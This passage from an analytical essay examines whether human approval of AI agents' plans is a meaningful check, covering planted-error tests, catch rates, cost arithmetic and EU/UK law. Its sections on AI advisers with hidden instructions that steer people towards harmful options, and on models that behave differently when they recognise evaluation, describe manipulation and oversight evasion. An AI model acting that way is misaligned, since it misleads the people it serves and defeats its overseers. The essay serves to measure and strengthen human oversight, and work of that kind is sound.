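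The post also reports a comparison from real use. In May and June 2026, Anthropic sampled sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The difference appeared at every level of severity.

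But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the pipeline may flag sessions in one mode more readily than in the other. Suppose developers ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automated ones, perhaps because automated sessions run longer. There would then be 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with the automated check, so the automated check would have the higher rate of harm. The post doesn't give the number of sessions in either group. Users also chose their own mode, so the people who approve by hand may be working on riskier systems. The comparison would be much stronger if Anthropic had assigned the mode at random or graded a random sample of all sessions.

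### Finding escaped errors without planting any

A company can measure override accuracy and the catch rate from ordinary work by having someone else review a random sample of past decisions. The second reviewer needs more time and better information than the approver had, and must not know the approver's decision or which plan the AI recommended. The sample should include both approved and refused plans.

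Suppose a team approved 6,000 recommended plans last year and refused 400. Reviewers re-examine 300 of the approved plans and find serious flaws in 6, or 2%. They re-examine 100 of the refused plans and find flaws in 20. At these rates, the team approved about 120 flawed plans and stopped about 80.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 120 | 5,880 | 6,000 |
| Refused | 80 | 320 | 400 |

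The team's catch rate is then 80 out of 200, or 40%, its false alarm rate is about 5%, and its override accuracy is 20%. Getting these figures didn't require planting flawed plans or misleading anyone. The catch rate is a rough estimate because it depends on 6 flawed plans in a sample of 300. The number of flawed plans that got through could be anywhere from about 55 to 258, which puts the catch rate between about 24% and 59%, before allowing for uncertainty about the refused plans.

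A second reviewer who shares the approver's blind spots will pass the same flawed plans, making the catch rate look better than it is. Running the plans is a better test where possible. For a database job, testers can run the agent's recorded first recommendation on a copy of the database, whether or not the developer approved it, and compare the result with the actual outcome. This takes some computing time, but it provides the "AI alone" condition and shows whether a plan that replaced a refused one was any better.

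The other method is to trace defects found later back to the approval. If customers complain in March that their parcels went to old addresses, the company can look up who approved the migration, how long that person took and whether the screen showed the flaw. Chan and colleagues propose doing this systematically for the work AI systems produce inside AI companies, such as code changes and analyses of experiments. For a random sample of outputs, a company would record what kind of human review each one had, how much AI helped with the review, what defects were found, how serious they were, and whether they were found during the review, after it, or only once the work was in use.

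Suppose reviewers find 30 defects, tests find another 10 before release, and 20 more appear afterwards. The review found half of the known defects, so its catch rate is at most 50%, and that limit will drop as more defects surface. The tests might also have found some of the 30 without the review. Running the same tests on the version that the reviewer sent back would show which ones.

Chan and colleagues rate this as one of the most laborious of their 14 measures. People disagree about what counts as a defect, particularly in scientific analysis, and "human review" could mean a glance at one company and a detailed audit at another. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed work can also mislead. If staff look hardest at plans that touch customer data, those plans may well have the most defects later because they are the most difficult. To learn what review achieves, a company would have to choose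 at random which of its routine plans are reviewed more closely.

### When approving unseen is the better policy

Checking takes time, and sometimes the time is worth more than the errors it prevents. Let *k* be the cost of checking one plan, *c* the cost of an error that escapes, and *p* the share of plans that are wrong. Approving unseen costs *p* × *c* per plan on average. Checking costs *k*, if the check always finds the error. Checking is therefore worthwhile when *p* is above the break-even error rate:

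break-even error rate = k / c

If the developer needs 10 minutes to read plan B, and fixing lost address changes would take 20 hours, the break-even rate is 10 minutes / 1,200 minutes, or about 0.8%. She should read the plans if more than one in 120 has a flaw like that.

Real checks miss some errors, so the formula needs *h*, the share of errors that only the check would stop. The break-even rate becomes *k* / (*h* × *c*). Including *h* substantially changes the rate for permission prompts. The table assumes that a prompt takes 5 seconds to read and that the damage from a dangerous command takes 10 hours to repair.

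| Who reads the prompt | Errors stopped that nothing else stops | Checking pays if dangerous commands are more common than |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who catches everything | 100% | 1 in 7,200 |
| Anthropic's testers, with no classifier | 13.6% | about 1 in 980 |
| The same testers behind the classifier | 0.6% | about 1 in 41 |

It seems very unlikely that one in 41 of a current coding agent's commands would do 10 hours of damage, so on these assumptions approving prompts behind a classifier isn't worth anyone's time. If the damage were 1,000 hours, that break-even rate would be about 1 in 4,100, and the answer would be much less clear. Needless refusals would raise all the break-even rates.

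Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans. If a tenth of those rejections each prevented a flaw that would have wasted 20 hours, spending 10 minutes reading each plan would save an average of about 47 minutes.

An approver can also stop checking partway. Lijo (2026) calculates when to stop in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint by an independent researcher. Suppose a flaw takes another 5 minutes to find on average, however long the approver has already searched. Fixing it takes 10 minutes if the approver finds it and 600 if not, so finding it saves 590 minutes. If a flaw remains, another minute of searching has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding it. That minute is worthwhile as long as the chance that an unfound flaw remains is above 5 / 590, or about 0.85%.

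With a sensible checker, the flawed drafts that get through therefore make up about 0.85% of all drafts, whether the AI gets 2% wrong or 30%. If the AI improves, she spends less time checking and the finished work has just as many flaws, until the AI is so good that she stops checking. If errors hold steady while a company's agent improves, the company shouldn't assume that its approvers have become careless. The figure depends on the assumptions about how she searches, and it is only approximate if she stops at the first flaw she finds.

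In the model, trusting the AI too much loses more time than trusting it too little. Someone who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of checking per task but loses about 33 minutes overall, after accounting for the errors they miss. Someone who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses about 7 minutes overall.

Lijo tested part of this with an AI model as the checker, so the results are not direct evidence about people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs that each held nine figures from company filings. Its instructions counted each figure it looked up as 3 minutes and each error it missed as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average only if more than 27 / 600, or 4.5%, of drafts were wrong. When the reviewer learned that 2% of drafts were wrong, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 10% and above, it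 checked every figure. When Lijo told it 3% and the real rate was 30%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the real rate.

In another part of the experiment, the reviewer checked every line of 20 drafts by a smaller model and changed nothing, because all of them were already correct. Drafting and reviewing together cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the larger model write the briefs alone, for the same result.

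Nobody knows *p* in advance. By the same arithmetic as for planted errors, a company must audit about 67 plans and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 4.5%, and about 360 to be as confident that it is below the shop's 0.8%. A company that wants to stop checking plans needs these audits first, and has to repeat them when a new model replaces the one it audited.

The cost *c* is just as uncertain, and an average can hide rare, severe flaws. If 99 flaws in 100 take an hour to fix and the last one deletes the only copy of the customer records, the break-even rate depends almost entirely on that last one, a kind of flaw the company may never have seen. It makes more sense to calculate a separate rate for plans that could do irreversible damage, and to approve without review only plans that can be reversed.

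## From test results to the claim that the check is real

Suppose a company plants 200 errors among its coding agent's plans. Its developers catch 160 of them and turn down only 5% of the matching sound plans, so the company tells its customers that human approval protects them. The test alone doesn't justify that claim. With its assumptions written out, the company's argument looks like this:

1. Approvers catch planted errors and rarely turn down sound plans.
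2. Planted errors resemble real ones.
3. People act in tests as they do the rest of the time.
4. The result lasts.
5. The recommender is not working to get a bad plan approved.
6. Therefore, human selection among the agent's plans is a real check.

The developers' 80% figure is evidence about premise 1 but doesn't settle the next four. Even if all five premises are true, refusing a plan helps only if a better plan runs instead.

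### Catching planted errors

The paid testers who approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts would clearly not satisfy premise 1. The company can reply that its own developers did far better on systems they know. But it still has to decide beforehand what result is good enough, because otherwise it could call any result a success.

The standard can come from the damage the company is willing to accept. Suppose the agent produces 1,000 plans a year, 10 of them have a serious flaw, and each flaw that gets through costs 200 hours. Without any check the company would lose 2,000 hours a year. If it can tolerate a loss of 100, its approvers have to stop 95% of the flaws:

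required catch rate = 1 − (tolerable loss / loss without a check)

If it can tolerate 500 hours, the required rate is 75%. Even then, the developers' 80% doesn't quite establish premise 1, because the 95% confidence interval for 160 out of 200 starts at about 74%. Testers should write down a required rate for each kind of flaw before planting any, and consider the premise established only if the whole confidence interval is above that rate.

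### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Testers can only plant errors they have thought of, and they get most of their ideas from errors that somebody noticed. Their tests therefore leave out the errors nobody noticed, which approvers are presumably worst at catching. Suppose 60% of the agent's real errors resemble the planted ones, and approvers catch 80% of these. Suppose also that the other 40% are missing steps, which approvers catch 10% of the time. The real catch rate is then 52%, while the catch rate measured in the test is 80%.

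An inserted flaw can also be easier to spot than a real one. When an agent misreads the code, the mistake tends to appear in the plan, the summary and the agent's answers to questions. When testers cut a step out of a sound plan, the summary may still say that no address changes will be lost, a contradiction the developer could notice. If the testers keep the flawed text out of the agent's conversation history, as they should for safety, the agent may answer a developer's questions about address changes from the sound version.

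Software engineers plant small faults in a program to see whether its automatic tests find them, and they have faced a similar doubt about this method. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), René Just and colleagues examined 357 real faults from five open-source programs. For 73% of them, the tests that exposed the real fault also exposed additional planted ones. The study involved automatic tests rather than people, but it suggests that planted faults can stand in for most real faults, though not for a sizeable minority.

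The best reply to the objection is to replay the agent's own mistakes. The company runs past plans on copies of its databases and shows the plans that fail, with the agent's original explanations, to developers who haven't seen them. Each explanation then contains the same misreading as its plan. Replay still misses any flaw that doesn't show up on a copy.

Testers can check whether planted flaws resemble real ones by giving engineers 60 flawed plans, half with real flaws and half with planted ones, and asking them to tell which are which. Guessing would get about 30 right. If the engineers get 45 right, the planted flaws are recognisably different. Testers can also compare the share of planted flaws a team catches with the share of real flaws it caught in past decisions, using a second review to find the ones it missed. If a team catches 80% of planted flaws but only 40% of real ones, either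 the real flaws are harder to see or the team looks less carefully when nobody is testing it.

### Behaviour in tests and at work

People who suspect they are being tested may look harder than usual, so planted-flaw tests plausibly overstate real detection, as Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. These tests can also understate detection, as may have happened with Anthropic's paid testers.

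A company can keep planting errors indefinitely, as airports do, so that people's behavior under testing is their normal behavior. It can't make that argument if it plants errors for one month and quotes the result for two years.

Testers could measure the effect of suspicion by telling a random half of the teams that this is a test month, and telling the rest only that tests happen at some point in the year. If the informed teams catch 85% of planted flaws and the others catch 60%, then 60% is the better estimate of the catch rate on an ordinary day. Asking people afterwards whether they suspected a test is less reliable, because someone who has just caught a glaring flaw may well start to wonder whether it was planted.

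### How long a result lasts

An approver who sees hundreds of good plans may stop checking them, and the company may replace the model behind the agent. By September, a test result from March may no longer hold for either the approver or the agent.

It makes sense to give the test result an expiry date. Hsu and colleagues propose standard reliability profiles for banks' AI agents, with worked examples for a coding agent and an agent that sorts money-laundering alerts. In both examples, the reliability claim lapses after one month, or sooner if the model or the controls around it change materially. The changes they list as ending a claim mostly concern the agent and its permissions. A doubled workload or a new team of approvers could weaken the human check just as much, so a company should add these to its own list.

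Retesting requires many planted errors. A company needs about 290 in each round to have an 80% chance of noticing that a catch rate has fallen from 80% to 70%. With 200, it would miss a fall of that size more than a third of the time. For a team of 50 developers tested monthly, 290 is about six each, or 3% of their plans if each reviews ten a day. If only one plan in a thousand is really flawed, planting errors that often is enough to change how developers review their other plans.

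### An adviser with a hidden preference

Planted errors resemble honest mistakes, so they reveal little about an agent that steers people towards a bad plan. This can happen without malice. For example, a hosting company might offer a coding agent that favours plan C because C keeps two of the company's databases running for two weeks.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomized trial of such steering with 233 people. Each person considered three hypothetical decisions, either all financial, such as buying a fitness tracker, or all emotional, such as responding to criticism at work. Each decision had one option that best suited the stated needs and three that would do some harm. People rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

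One group got a neutral adviser, a second got an adviser with hidden instructions to promote a particular harmful option, and a third got the same adviser as the second, also given a list of established persuasion methods. The table shows how often people's top choice got worse or better after the conversation. "Worse" includes moving from one harmful option to another.

| | Neutral adviser | Hidden option | Hidden option plus persuasion methods |
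|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, worse | 28.3% or 35.8% | 61.4% or 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Financial, better | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional, worse | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, better | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Where the table gives two figures, the lower comes from the paper's results section and the higher from its abstract. The hidden option raised the rate of harmful changes by about 26 to 33 percentage points for financial decisions and 30 for emotional ones. The list of persuasion methods made no significant difference to these rates. Most people still found the steering advisers helpful. For financial decisions, 13% of people with the plain hidden-option adviser and 29% with the enhanced one mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Asking approvers whether an agent seems trustworthy would therefore be a poor safeguard.

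Nobody in the trial stood to lose anything, and the advisers all ran on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. The six groups had about 39 people each, and each person's three decisions aren't independent, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 699 independent decisions. Some people switched to harmful options even with the neutral adviser, and Sabour and colleagues suspect that the model's own biases contributed. A long conversation also gives an adviser more room to persuade than a single page with an "approve" button, so the developer is less exposed to persuasion than these participants were, but she usually has less time to discover a problem.

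According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a 2026 Anthropic trial had 50 analysts experienced in working out causes from data use Claude Code to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand its advice programme. The analysts made four choices, such as how to measure productivity, each between two reasonable options. Without their knowledge, each agent argued for a randomly assigned option. The agents were told not to distort the data and to give way if the evidence went against their option.

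The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when about 50% would be expected without influence. With two options, the follower share is (0.86 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 72%. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that agreement ranged from 81% to 92% across the four choices. Analysts who had already stated a preference changed it 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed.

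This design comes close to assigning the "recommended" mark by lottery, except that chance decided what the agent argued for. Both options were always reasonable, so the result applies to choices between sound plans, where the owner's needs ought to decide, and doesn't show that experts let flawed plans through. Anthropic's researchers also deliberately made the agents' preferences stronger than usual. The agents had less effect on the final recommendation, which depended more on calculated figures and a set threshold. Of the analysts whose agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% recommended expansion, compared with 36% of those whose agent didn't. Checkable figures may limit an agent's influence, although the analysts' earlier choices had helped to produce these figures.

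A company would struggle to prove that its agent has no hidden preference, because AI models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, as Pistillo and colleagues point out. It could better defend premise 5 by giving approvers information that doesn't come from the agent, such as the results of running the plan on a copy of the database.

To find out how much depends on premise 5, testers could give a random half of consenting approvers a neutral agent and the other half an agent instructed to favour a flawed plan. Both groups would face the same flaw, and any harm would be blocked. If approvers catch the flaw 80% of the time with the neutral agent but only 40% with the other, the company can still claim a check against honest mistakes, but not against an agent that works for somebody else.

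### When measures become targets

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control. Measures of human approval are easy to spoil in this way, often by managers trying to make approvers more careful.

Suppose a rule requires reviewers to refuse 10% of plans. If 20 of 1,000 plans are wrong, at least 80 of the 100 refusals will be of sound plans, even if the reviewers catch every wrong one. At half an hour each, those 80 refusals waste 40 hours. Reviewers can also meet the quota by refusing a plan over a file name and approving the corrected version a minute later. The refusal rate then looks healthy, but the real flaws still get through.

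A forced delay makes review times a poor sign of whether people read the plan. Suppose the "approve" button stays locked for 30 seconds. A developer who used to approve in eight seconds now reads her email until it unlocks, and the log shows a 31-second review. Some people may use the time to read the plan, and a company could check this by locking the button for a random half of reviewers and comparing catch rates. But the delay removes the eight-second approvals that showed when people weren't reading.

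Written reasons are no more reliable as evidence, even when a company asks for reasons specific to the plan. Mediafax reports that in Anthropic's trial, 77% of analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one of their explanations, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% said where the arguments came from. A reason that mentions the address changes may have come from the agent's summary. Testers can compare each reason with the summary and give little weight to any that match.

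Tests with planted errors can be gamed too. If developers' bonuses depend on their catch rates, they will warn each other about the plans that contain planted errors. If a manager's bonus depends on the team's rate, the manager may prefer errors that are easy to catch. Hsu and colleagues say that tests like these need labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. It would also help if the people who choose the errors didn't report to anyone who benefits from a high score.

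### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit decisions. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

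These requirements mostly concern what people are able to do. The article sets no minimum catch rate, and a provider could plausibly meet much of it with good instructions and a clear override button. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Even then, two people who rely on the same poor photograph could easily make the same mistake.

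Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys. The agent that moves the shop's database probably isn't high-risk under the Act.

Data protection law comes closer to addressing rubber-stamping. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company can't avoid this restriction just by having an employee sign each decision. Human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the person must have the authority and competence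 to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying automatic profiles without any real influence on the result doesn't count as human oversight.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Whether a score counts as a decision therefore depends partly on how strongly it influences the lender, and randomly withholding scores from some loan officers could measure this influence.

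Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition protects careful reviewers who routinely agree because the system is nearly always right. The regulator has also suggested mystery-shopping exercises, in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading data to see whether they disagree with the AI. None of the other legal or regulatory texts comes as close to asking for planted errors.

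### Habituation testing and seeded flaws

Hsu and colleagues want banks to keep planting errors among an agent's real proposals to test whether reviewers who have got used to approving proposals still notice the errors. They call this habituation testing.

The draft describes three levels of assurance. The lowest relies on a bank's own documents and settings, the middle on the bank's own tests, and the highest on an independent assessor's tests. Even at the highest level, the assessor needs the approval logs of the actual deployment. A test somewhere else can't show how this bank's reviewers behave, so a vendor can't certify the approval step in advance.

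The draft leaves the minimum catch rate open and says that linking any threshold to a level of autonomy needs validation in the field. It also lists as an open research question whether tests of reviewer complacency predict how people handle unusual cases in real operations, which combines premises 2 and 3. Researchers could answer this by ranking 40 teams by their catch rates on planted flaws, re-examining 300 past decisions from each, and checking whether the better half of the teams let fewer real flaws through. If 2% of proposals are flawed, those 12,000 decisions would contain about 240 flaws. That would be enough to distinguish a 60% catch rate from a 40% one, but not to detect a much smaller difference.

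Habituation testing doesn't test premise 5, because the planted proposals are honest mistakes. Pistillo and colleagues are more concerned with that premise. They use "handoff" to describe how leading AI companies are passing their own research and development to AI agents, including the review of other agents' work. They fear that some of those agents will pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and want governments to require figures on how well the remaining human review works.

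One proposed figure is the share of deliberately planted flaws, such as a hidden way into a program, that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. On its own, this figure could hide a failure by the human reviewers. If the monitors flag 95% of the flaws, the combined miss rate can't exceed 5%, even if the reviewers catch nothing. Companies should therefore also report the share of flaws that the reviewers caught among those the monitors missed.

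A flag doesn't guarantee that a person will review the transcript, either. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures of about 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, of which staff review about 50. If staff picked those 50 at random, a flagged flaw would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. But AI systems filter and summarise the flags first, so whether a flaw reaches a person depends mostly on the filter. Pistillo and colleagues have a separate measure of how long people take to review and fix flagged problems, which covers part of this gap.

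They suggest planting flawed proposals among the decisions that a company reserves for people, such as releasing a model, and measuring the share that people override. Like any catch rate, this share has to be compared with how often people override sound proposals. They cite clinical laboratories as a precedent, since American law requires them to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. They found no published test of this kind for the human reviewers who work behind AI monitors. Anthropic says it hasn't evaluated its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

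### Evidence from weakest to strongest

We can grade the evidence using the four imaginary approvers: the careful checker whose AI system is always right, the random rejecter, the delegator who never looks, and the like-minded approver, who here shares the agent's blind spot.

Weak evidence can refute the claim that the check is real even when it can't support it, as Cigna's 1.2-second reviews showed. If the AI system is always right, outcomes can't distinguish a careful checker from a delegator, because both get the same results. The last two grades in the table therefore keep the replayed errors as well as running the approved plans on a copy.

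| Evidence | Which approvers it separates | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that a person must approve | None | Plans ran without approval |
| Logs of decisions and review times | The careful checker from the delegator, by time spent; the random rejecter stands out, but could pass for a discerning reviewer | Most approvals were too fast for reading, or approvers accepted far more plans than were right |
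| Randomly marked plans, including one with a visible flaw | The delegator and the random rejecter, who mostly take the marked plan, from the other two | The mark helps the flawed plan as much as a sound one |
| Invented errors in a one-off test, with matched sound plans | The careful checker from the delegator and the random rejecter; the like-minded approver may pass | Approvers refuse flawed plans no more often than sound ones |
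| The agent's own past errors, replayed unannounced in ordinary work and repeated over time | All four, since the like-minded approver now misses the errors she shares with the agent | For some serious kind of error, the catch rate starts at or falls to the false alarm rate |
| The same, with a random half of the plans running without the approver, behind the same automatic checks | All four, and it shows whether the careful checker's catches add anything | Results are no better with the approver than without her |
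| The same, with an agent instructed to favour the flawed plan | All four, and also careful checkers with their own information from those who depend on the agent's account | Approvers refuse the favoured flawed plan hardly more often than a sound one |
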